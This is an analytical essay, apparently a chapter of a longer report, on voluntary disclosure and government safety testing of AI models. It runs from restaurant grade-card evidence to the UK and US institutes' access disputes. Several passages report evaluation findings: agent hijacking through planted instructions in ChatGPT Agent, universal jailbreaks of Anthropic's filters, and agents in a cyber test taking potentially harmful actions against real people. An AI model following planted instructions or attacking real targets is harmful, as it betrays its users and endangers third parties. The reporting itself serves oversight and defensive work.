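Customers rewarded an A when restaurants had to post their grade cards. When posting was optional, restaurants with a C did about as well as those with an A, as far as the data could show. The estimates for the lower grades were somewhat below the estimate for an A, so there may have been a modest penalty, but the results don't suggest that customers assumed the worst when a restaurant posted no card.

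Jin and Leslie suggest that customers misread the missing cards. News coverage stressed that posting was compulsory without explaining that many cities had left it optional, so a customer who saw no card could easily conclude that the restaurant had not yet been inspected. This is a conjecture, because the data cover grades and revenue but not what each restaurant displayed. It fits Dye's model, in which buyers cannot tell a firm with a bad result from one with no result.

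In the first quarter of 1998, restaurants had no card to show about 85% of the time because they had not yet had their first inspection under the new system, so a missing card gave customers little reason for suspicion. By the fourth quarter, the figure had fallen to 4%. Customers who kept track should have grown more suspicious of missing cards during the year, but the revenue data stop at the end of 1998, too early to show whether they did.

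### When good restaurants keep quiet

Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary grade cards for restaurants in 2011, with grades from A to D. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) examined inspections there from 2007 to 2013 and found that only 58% of those under the new system led to a grade posted online. Disclosure therefore fell well short of full unraveling, in which all but the worst restaurants reveal their grades.

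More surprisingly, the better A restaurants tended not to disclose their grades, while the weaker A restaurants and the stronger B restaurants tended to, apparently to stand out from the rest. *Incomplete Disclosure* favours the explanation that the better restaurants used silence as a countersignal, to show that they did not need the card to prove their quality.

A buyer who follows the advice to assume the worst about every silent seller will underrate any that are excellent. A well-regarded AI developer might likewise skip an outside test because it thinks its reputation is enough. Customers who suspect this have a sensible reason not to penalise silence very heavily, and a developer with something to hide can benefit from their doubt.

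### The dispute over illness

Jin and Leslie also estimated that the cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20% under compulsory posting and by 13% under voluntary posting. A fall in illness would show that kitchens had actually become cleaner. Scores alone were weaker evidence because inspectors had evidently become more lenient. Once the cards existed, scores bunched at exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A.

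Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide introduced restaurant grading after the study appeared. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the debates it identified. It also re-analyzed the result and concluded that it does not hold up.

The original hospital data began in 1995. Ho and colleagues extended them to cover 1983 to 2009 and collected reports of salmonella cases going back to 1964. The longer record showed a severe salmonella outbreak in Southern California that peaked around 1994 and appeared to come mainly from contamination at a single large egg ranch. Illness was therefore already falling before the restaurant grade cards were introduced, and it fell in neighbouring counties too. In Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the rate of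 reported salmonella cases dropped by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues then ran the original statistical model on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced the cards when Los Angeles did. None had changed its grading policy in those years, so a sound model should have shown no effect. The model showed apparent reductions in hospital admissions of about 27% under compulsory posting and 24% under voluntary posting for Los Angeles, and about 24% and 27% for the neighbouring counties. When the researchers compared Los Angeles with those neighbours and corrected an omission in the model, the effect disappeared.

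In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to the rest of California. They accepted that the decline was pronounced only relative to central and northern California, and insignificant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that the benefits of grading might have spilled over into neighbouring counties.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this spillover explanation implausible. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the decline there had begun in 1994. The supposed effect also appeared at full strength in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors could have reached most of the county's 20,000 or more restaurants. Spillovers would also undermine the original study, which relied on its comparison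 areas being unaffected by the policy. Adding two earlier years of data showed that illness in Los Angeles and northern California already followed different trends before grading began.

The critics have the stronger argument, but they have not proved that the cards did not improve health. According to an earlier draft by Ho and colleagues, better study designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects, because a small number of outbreaks account for most hospital admissions.

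The evidence that kitchens became cleaner is weaker without the illness result. In a summary for the magazine Choices, Jin and Leslie wrote that only 25% of Los Angeles restaurants had the equivalent of A-grade hygiene before the cards. About 70% scored above 90 by the end of 1998, but lenient inspectors and new scoring rules account for part of that rise. Building faults, such as inadequate ventilation, are better evidence because inspectors cannot easily overlook them when the next inspector may notice. Jin and Leslie found that these faults fell by about 19%. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores or revenue, so their work does not affect the evidence about how customers treated a missing card.

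### The price of a bad result

The revenue figures also suggest how much a published flaw costs a business. When restaurants had to post their grades, one with a B took in about 5% less than it would have with an A. For the average restaurant, with annual revenue of roughly $260,000, that is about $13,000 a year.

However, a C lowered a restaurant's revenue by only 1% compared with the period before the cards, while an A raised it by 5.7%. In the worked model, by contrast, a published flaw moved three times as much business as a clean result. Average restaurant revenue rose after the cards were introduced, which looks more like the assurance game, with its extra reward for joint testing. But Jin and Leslie compared restaurants that had cards with others still waiting for one, so part of the gain from an A may have been business taken from the restaurants without cards.

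A price index covering Los Angeles and two neighbouring counties suggests that restaurant prices fell when the cards arrived, so higher revenue did not necessarily make restaurants better off. Jin and Leslie regard this evidence as only suggestive, but prices would be likely to fall if the cards made it easier for customers to shop around. The apparent fall also lends some support to Hotz and Xiao's worry that disclosure can increase price competition and so deter even good firms from disclosing.

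The way a flaw is presented affects how strongly buyers react to it. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with the City of San Francisco and Yelp, a website where customers review businesses. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A later alert, shown only for restaurants with poor conditions and high-risk violations, reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were less likely to receive a second, which is some evidence that prominent bad news leads businesses to fix problems. The loss of actual sales may have been smaller than the drop in purchase intentions.

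Some sellers of packaged food had profited from silence. Hotz and Xiao cite a 2000 study by Alan Mathios, which found that high-fat salad dressings lost a large share of their sales after American law required nutrition labels on all food products. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled dressings, they would have had little reason to switch when the labels appeared.

In each of these cases, the rules exposed good and bad sellers alike. Alder, by contrast, would be the only seller with a published flaw. The Los Angeles figures show how much a restaurant loses from a B when the restaurant next door has to post its grade too. A restaurant with a B might have lost more if its neighbour had been able to hide a C.

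### Buyers of AI models

Restaurants differ too much from AI for the percentages to carry over. But customers in Los Angeles did not punish silence because they could think of an innocent explanation for it, and the same may be true of AI buyers. AI developers have more such explanations available than restaurants did. By the end of 1998, an inspector had visited nearly every restaurant in the county, so a missing card meant that the owner had chosen not to show it, but an AI developer that publishes nothing may never have let an evaluator in.

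Frequent releases make this worse. In Los Angeles, "not yet inspected" stopped being a good excuse after a few months, but a developer that replaces its model every few months can keep using it. Customers also get less feedback that might teach them to be suspicious. By the time a serious flaw in Birch's model becomes known, Birch may be selling a newer one and can say the problem is in the past.

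The lack of a common inspection affects sellers as well as buyers. Before 1998, Los Angeles restaurants could have posted their inspection scores in the window, and customers could have asked to see the official report. Jin and Leslie wondered why restaurants had not posted their scores, and thought the reason might be the lack of a standard format that everyone recognised. Similarly, an AI developer can publish a good result, but customers have no familiar scale to judge it by and no rival's grade to compare it with. This makes the result worth less to the developer and weakens the main incentive to volunteer.

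Business and government buyers, unlike diners, can make outside test results a condition of purchase and read them under a confidentiality agreement. If enough large customers did this, a developer that stayed out of testing would lose sales even if no results became public. Smaller customers would be no better informed unless they could see which models the large ones had rejected.

Such buyers would probably press harder over flaws that could hurt them directly, such as a model that leaks their data. Diners have good reason to care about a restaurant's grade because a dirty restaurant could make them ill. A company that licenses Birch's model to summarise contracts loses little if a stranger uses the same model to write malicious software. It might reasonably ignore both Birch's silence and Alder's published flaw, unless it feared for its own reputation. Alder would then have less to lose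 by testing, but K would stay low too.

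## Britain's AI Security Institute and the models it did not see

AISI, the British government's evaluator, has no legal power to demand a model, and neither developers nor the government has to disclose which models AISI has tested. Buyers therefore often do not know which developers held models back, and cannot hold it against them. AISI's history since 2023 shows that a voluntary regime can get a lot from developers, but that the public learns little about those that do not take part.

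### What companies promised in 2023

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models, as Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. That November he launched AISI at a summit he hosted for governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park.

The official text on testing is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from a session on 2 November. Ten companies attended, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. They and the governments present "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. They agreed that models should be assessed before and after release. But the statement does not commit any company to hand over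 a model, and it sets no deadline or penalty.

The statement also divides the work between governments, and this division became important in 2026. Governments would ensure outside evaluation of models "developed within their countries" and plan to share the results with countries where developers deploy those models. Read literally, this means the United States would oversee the testing of American models, and Britain would have a stronger claim to see the results than to test the models itself. Under the statement, governments also remain responsible for protecting their own citizens from models used in their countries.

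Sunak described the outcome more strongly the same day. In his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models.

It is still unclear whether the companies made a firm commitment. Sunak had a reason to claim as much success as possible, and even his version does not specify which company would send which model to whom. But the companies do not seem to have contradicted him publicly, and some people in AI policy recall hearing, including from AISI staff, that commitments existed. There was probably a spoken understanding whose terms nobody published. If so, a developer that did not take part could say it had never promised anything,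 and its rivals had no agreed standard for judging it. Even in an assurance game, such a vague promise would have done little to persuade a rival to test.

### The first reports of missing models

In April 2024 Politico reported that the arrangement was failing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with AISI before release, according to a summary in a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models the month before, and Politico's sources expected new models from OpenAI and Meta soon.

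Meta and Anthropic gave different reasons. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement" and said the company was working with AISI on how to do it. Neither mentioned bad publicity, but a company would be unlikely to give a journalist that reason.

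Politico's report may also have been wrong. One participant in an online discussion of it wrote that people at AISI, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had privately called it very wrong, and that Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing unreleased models. These people reportedly could not say more because information about unreleased models is secret. The claim is anonymous hearsay, though secrecy is a plausible reason for their silence. It would also have made it hard for a developer to prove it had cooperated, and could have helped one that had refused to conceal it.

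### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing details of its safety testing. When Time magazine later pressed the company, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said it had shared the model with AISI and other outside experts, including Apollo Research. However, AISI received the model only after its release, so it could look for flaws only once the public already had the model.

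Time published this on 29 August, along with an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. In it, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind of breaking international pledges on safe AI development. They wrote that releasing the model without details of its testing "sets a dangerous precedent" and asked the company to clarify its commitment.

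The public learned five months after the release that AISI had not seen the model beforehand. Until then, customers who wanted to buy only models that AISI had tested in advance could not have known to avoid this one. A year earlier, Politico had singled out the model's developer, Google DeepMind, for cooperating, so a developer's past cooperation was a poor guide to how it would handle its next release.

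Pre-release access continued. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported in September 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still sharing models with British and American government testers, although no rule required it. According to a parliamentary question, Google DeepMind gave AISI early access to its next major model, Gemini 3. The letter may have helped, but the timing alone does not establish that.

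### The government declines to say

The same parliamentary question asked whether AISI had received equivalent access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, would not say. In his answer of 14 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), he wrote that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it tests or has access to, citing commercial and security sensitivities. AISI aims to publish results where it can.

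This policy undermines the main force that could push developers to volunteer. Suppose a careful customer finds no AISI report on Birch's model. Birch may have refused a test, AISI may have tested the model and kept the results private, or AISI may still be writing them up. The customer can't tell which, whereas diners in Los Angeles could at least see that a grade card was missing, even though they misread its absence. If the customer avoids every model without a published result, they punish developers that cooperated confidentially along with those that refused. K in the worked model therefore stays low even if buyers want to punish refusal.

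The secrecy protects companies' plans for unreleased models, which are commercially valuable. AISI might also lose access if the government embarrassed developers. The commercial reason is much weaker once a model is on sale, and the government could then say whether AISI had tested it before release without saying what AISI found.

The government has disclosed which models AISI tested when it suited the government to do so. In September 2026, when journalists asked about a model that AISI had not received, a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. If the government names models only when access has gone well, its own disclosure is selective.

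### Findings about the developers that took part

AISI does publish results, and in 2026 it named the models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but did not release it publicly because it feared people would use the model to attack computer networks. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile in The Star. AISI published its results within six days of the announcement. Two days later, the government wrote to business leaders about the risk, according to Farrell's *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

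Those results showed what the model could do, and Anthropic had itself advertised the danger. AISI's findings in August were more awkward for developers because AI agents had taken potentially harmful actions against real people and organisations during a cyber test. AISI attributed 17 of these to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Meta.mk's *Нов инцидент на системите за вештачка интелигенција*, a Macedonian news report. The attempts failed and caused no real-world harm.

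AISI had deliberately removed safeguards and connected the models to the internet. Both companies replied that these conditions did not reflect normal use. Their objection was fair, but the Australian site iTnews still named Anthropic in its headline, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

This is an example of disclosure asymmetry. Only the developer of a model with secret weights can supply a version with weakened safeguards. Readers therefore learned how Anthropic's and OpenAI's models behaved in these conditions but could not compare them with a closed model from a company that had refused. That company's model might have behaved worse or not behaved this way at all. Nobody has published figures showing whether Anthropic or OpenAI lost customers because of the findings.

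### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received it before release, although comparable American organisations had. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release testing. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

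Anthropic gave a partial explanation in its announcement, which Jones (2026) quotes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The company said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the American government to widen access in the US and abroad. It did not tell AISI why it had withheld the model.

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. He called this "our policy with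 every new frontier model" and explained that "they're American companies".

By then the dispute extended beyond Mythos 5.1. On 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get access to the new models, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

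The White House soon reversed its policy. The Telegraph reported the change on 11 October, and Narayan, now described as Britain's AI minister, announced it the next day. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on another's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

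Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the United States restored access after 17 days, which fits the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was 40 days if measured from the release of Mythos 5.1, and that is a long time for a test that is supposed to come before release.

AISI has since received at least one new model from OpenAI. On 1 December it published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Both took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's Turkish-language article *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber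 testini beş saatte*.

It is less clear whether Anthropic has resumed. The December results cover only OpenAI's models. Narayan's assurance was about the latest generation of models in general, so it did not settle whether AISI would get Mythos 5.1.

### Publicity or politics

Anthropic withheld a model from AISI within weeks of the institute's awkward findings about its predecessor. The timing raised suspicion that the company feared publicity, but no public evidence links its decision to that fear. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) mentioned both events in its headline but noted that Anthropic had not connected them.

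Politics explains more of what happened. In June the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its sister model, Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a set of American organisations the government had approved. By August, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, officials were also deciding which partners could use the most advanced models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. A company in this position had good reason to ask Washington before sending a new model to a foreign agency, even a friendly one.

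Anthropic's treatment of other testers supports the same conclusion. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received only the older Mythos 5 in September, although it had not made the August findings. Bad publicity also cannot explain why the White House made the same request of OpenAI. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the White House's request led Anthropic to stop AISI from reviewing Mythos 5.1.

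Anthropic has not confirmed this, and the political explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it on 3 September, two days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. If the White House applied its policy to every new frontier model, American agencies may already have finished testing Astra, or the formal request may have come later. Anthropic may also have feared publicity, though so far this is only a guess. Its openness to American testers does not rule that out, because government testing in the United States is largely confidential and a developer that feared exposure might prefer it.

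The episode is therefore weak evidence that unequal disclosure keeps developers away from AISI. It does show that voluntary testing depends on more than the developer and the evaluator. A foreign government can end the arrangement with a request, and the developer may have little reason to resist because it was never obliged to take part.

### Does an institute without legal power have any?

Several commentators saw the dispute as proof that AISI was set up on the wrong basis. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and called for compulsory testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argued that the United States increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious".

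AISI's record is better than these remarks suggest. In 2026 it tested at least Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra while they were not generally available. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said AISI also helped test Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report of AISI's parent department, say that AISI's pre-deployment tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

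Developers seem to act on what AISI tells them. According to the New York Times profile, AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and its testers took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Xander Davies, who leads the testers, said that companies try to fix the problems and report back. Much of this evidence comes from AISI and its department, which have an interest in the institute's success, and there is no independent count of how many vulnerabilities developers have repaired. Still, developers get skilled testing that they would struggle to buy, which helps explain why they kept coming back without a legal duty to do so.

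One company's participation can also protect the public from the models of companies that refused. After the December results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to disconnect systems that do not need internet access and to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported. This advice applies whichever developer's model an attacker uses.

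But AISI has this influence only over developers that give it access. It cannot make a developer fix a flaw or delay a release, and it does not learn how developers train their best models. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, evaluators said that current methods serve companies better than the public or regulators. The dozens of vulnerabilities also come from models that developers chose to submit, so they are not evidence of how safe other models are.

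A British law requiring developers to submit models for testing before release would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. No government was reported to have objected to early testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the law would probably have got AISI the model before Google launched it. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a law that applied to releases in Britain might never have covered it. The law would have covered Opus 5.5, which was on general sale. Anthropic would then have had to choose between obeying the law and following a White House request, or keep the model out of Britain until the two governments agreed.

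## Confidential government testing in the United States

Nearly every large American developer now lets the US government test its models, and the government publishes very little of what it finds. The worked model predicts this combination because developers don't lose business over confidential tests. But they also had other reasons to take part, some of which better match the dates when they joined.

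### How participation spread

CAISI, which does the testing, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. At that time, an executive order also required companies to share safety data on advanced models with the government.

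President Trump repealed that order within hours of taking office in January 2025. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute that June and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with it and later renegotiated their agreements to match the administration's priorities.

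On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed for testing in classified settings. CAISI did not say how many of its evaluations it had published.

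Stanciuc (2026), *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, cited a New York Times report that Meta was the lone holdout among major US developers. Seven weeks earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* had overlooked Meta and concluded that every major American developer now took part. Herald Business reported that officials had sent Meta confidential emails pressing it to sign. The quotation in the title of Hale (2026), *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, suggests that the two sides were close to a deal.

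It is unclear whether Meta has signed since. It did attend a White House meeting on 4 August about a new voluntary testing framework, and the companies there agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Meta's late arrival is odd, since Nick Clegg said in 2024 that the company's main relationship was with the American institute.

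### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The best public evidence that developers benefit from private testing comes from tests of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. In 2025 CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain conditions, could let an attacker control the agent's session remotely and impersonate the user. The testers' demonstration attack combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions where the agent will read and follow them. The attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to Whittaker in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

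CAISI and AISI also tested several versions of the filters that Anthropic used to block dangerous requests to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found ways past the filters, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Anthropic changed the system's design as a result.

A published flaw probably does much less damage under this arrangement than in the worked model, where the evaluator publishes it. OpenAI and Anthropic reported the problems themselves, after working on them, and could present the episode as proof of their diligence. But the evidence is one-sided because it depends on what the companies chose to report. A flaw that a developer never managed to fix would be unlikely to appear.

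Private testing by CAISI may also have been less useful to developers by 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI, the British institute, has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so it may have found more. CAISI may also have found flaws that the companies could not mention because the work was classified.

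### The June order and the August framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and can help choose those partners.

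The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. It provides for confidentiality, nondisclosure and the protection of intellectual property, but not for telling the public what a review found. It does not mention CAISI.

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but it did not release it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unreleased more than a month later. Only part of this secrecy follows from the order. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains that the cyber test and the threshold for covered models are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

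Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that a detailed measure of hacking ability could help attackers assess and improve their own systems. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the test itself secret. But if the whole process is secret, customers and smaller developers cannot tell whether officials apply the rules consistently. They also cannot tell whether a silent developer declined a review or never qualified for one.

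People briefed on the framework described some of its contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the model must be kept in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This would spare the government from testing unfinished models but leave companies little time to fix major problems.

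Nolan reads the limit on employees as covering the developer's own staff. This could be expensive, since developers use unreleased models in their own work. In the worked model, testing is worth 1 after ordinary costs. If a month of restricted access cost Alder another 2, even a completely confidential test would leave it 1 worse off. Alder would then take part only if it expected to lose more than 1 by refusing.

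In return, a developer learns the rules. Only companies in the process receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A developer can also find out before launch whether the government considers its model dangerous, and it has a say in who gets the model early. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers worry that customers may come to prefer models they regard as "government-approved". Such approval would raise K, the business that a clean result takes from an untested rival, even if no one published a finding. But the tested developer would gain at the expense of companies that cannot submit a model even if they want to.

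### Testing without consent

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases the weights of its models, so CAISI could download and test them without asking. CAISI published the results, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

This reverses the disclosure asymmetry between Alder and Birch. OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated, and most of what CAISI learned about their models stayed private, but DeepSeek had no such confidentiality. A customer relying on CAISI's reports could read about DeepSeek but would learn very little about the two American companies' models.

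Publishing flaws in the models of companies that refuse testing is more likely to discourage open release than to encourage cooperation. Refusing a test does not protect a developer if the evaluator will publish anyway, but the developer can still avoid exposure by keeping its weights secret. Cooperating would not have kept the flaws in DeepSeek's models secret either, because other researchers could still have tested the models and published what they found.

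Such reports may be unfair. Lutnick told CAISI to look for "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' AI systems" and to represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation. Those instructions give CAISI a stake in comparisons that favour American products. A tester who downloads a model's weights may also miss filters that the developer runs on its own service, which would make the model look less safe than the version most customers use. However, sceptics can repeat the tests on models with open weights, which they cannot do with CAISI's work on closed American models.

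CAISI stopped issuing public reports in June 2026. Officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the new order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. White House officials also had it remove the May announcement of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

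### Secrecy or pressure

Confidentiality meant that companies risked little by taking part, but it does not explain why several waited. CAISI was already testing models for OpenAI and Anthropic on these terms in 2024, and the next three agreements came almost two years later. Those three companies signed a month before the halt on publication, so they did not know that CAISI would stop publishing. Fox Business reported in *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* that Microsoft made a similar agreement with AISI at about the same time. AISI publishes some of its findings, so Microsoft evidently did not insist on complete secrecy. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that rigorous testing was essential to building trust, though a company would probably say that whatever its motives.

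Political pressure fits the timing better. A day before the May announcement, news outlets reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review of new models, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos. Companies may have volunteered hoping to avoid this. In June, the government used export controls to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market. It then worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). These interventions came too late to explain the May agreements, but they showed that the government could delay a model without a licensing law, which gave developers a strong reason to keep cooperating and Meta a strong reason to stop holding out.

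Pressure is a weaker explanation for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that joined first. Biden's order was in force when they signed and may have influenced them, but they continued after Trump repealed it and while his administration was promising to leave the industry alone. In June 2026, OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, which it is unlikely to have done if it regarded the tests as a burden. It may also have preferred a familiar civilian tester to security officials who might delay a release.

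The hope of government contracts does not explain well why Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk because it would not relax its limits on autonomous weapons, and Trump and the defence secretary set out a six-month phase-out of its products across the government. Anthropic renegotiated the agreement after this. It may have wanted to repair the relationship, but it had no secure government business to protect. Contracts could have mattered more to the other developers, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

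Both main explanations are probably partly right, with OpenAI and Anthropic taking part because they valued skilled, confidential testing, and most of the other developers because they faced the threat of something worse. Meta is the strongest evidence that confidentiality is not enough by itself, because officials had to press the company even though it could have had a private test at any time.

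### Concerns about independence

By November 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent head. In April the White House forced out its director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy chief.

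On 8 November two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer found that the centre had little influence over the decision to restrict Mythos and Fable, although it seems to have tested the model a few days earlier.

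Secrecy makes the critics' fear hard to check. It keeps test results from a company's customers, but it does little for a company that is out of favour with the government, because the officials who receive the results can delay its model or keep it from foreign users. The worked model's assumption that a confidential test does the developer no harm holds only if the developer trusts the government with bad news. Anthropic had less reason than most developers to trust the government, yet it still submitted its models.

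In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing. By November, a bipartisan bill proposed to make review by the NSA compulsory, MeriTalk reported. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

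## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

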